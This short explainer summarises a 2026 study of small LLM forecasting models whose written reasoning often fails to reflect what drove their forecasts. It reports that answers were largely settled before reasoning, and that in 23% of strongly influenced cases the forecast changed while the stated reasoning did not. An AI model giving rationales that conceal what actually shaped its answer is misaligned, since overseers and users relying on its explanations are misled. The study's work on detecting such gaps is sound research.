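People can choose a number first and find reasons afterwards. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, looked for this pattern in two small models trained for forecasting. When they had one model answer before writing any reasoning, it usually gave the same answer, with the same confidence, as it did after reasoning in full. Reasoning improved accuracy only a little. The researchers could tell which questions needed reasoning by how much the early answers varied, and skipping it on the rest cut the amount of text by 30% to 47% without losing accuracy.

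The researchers also removed news articles from the prompt to see whether the written reasoning changed along with the forecast. In 23% of the cases where an article had strongly influenced the forecast, the forecast changed but the reasoning did not. The reasoning disclosed the influence of planted evidence more reliably, failing to do so for only 2.9% of fabricated articles.

These are small models, and larger ones may give better or worse explanations of their forecasts. With any system they can rerun, readers can delete a source and ask again to test whether the forecast depended on it, which the rationale may not reveal.
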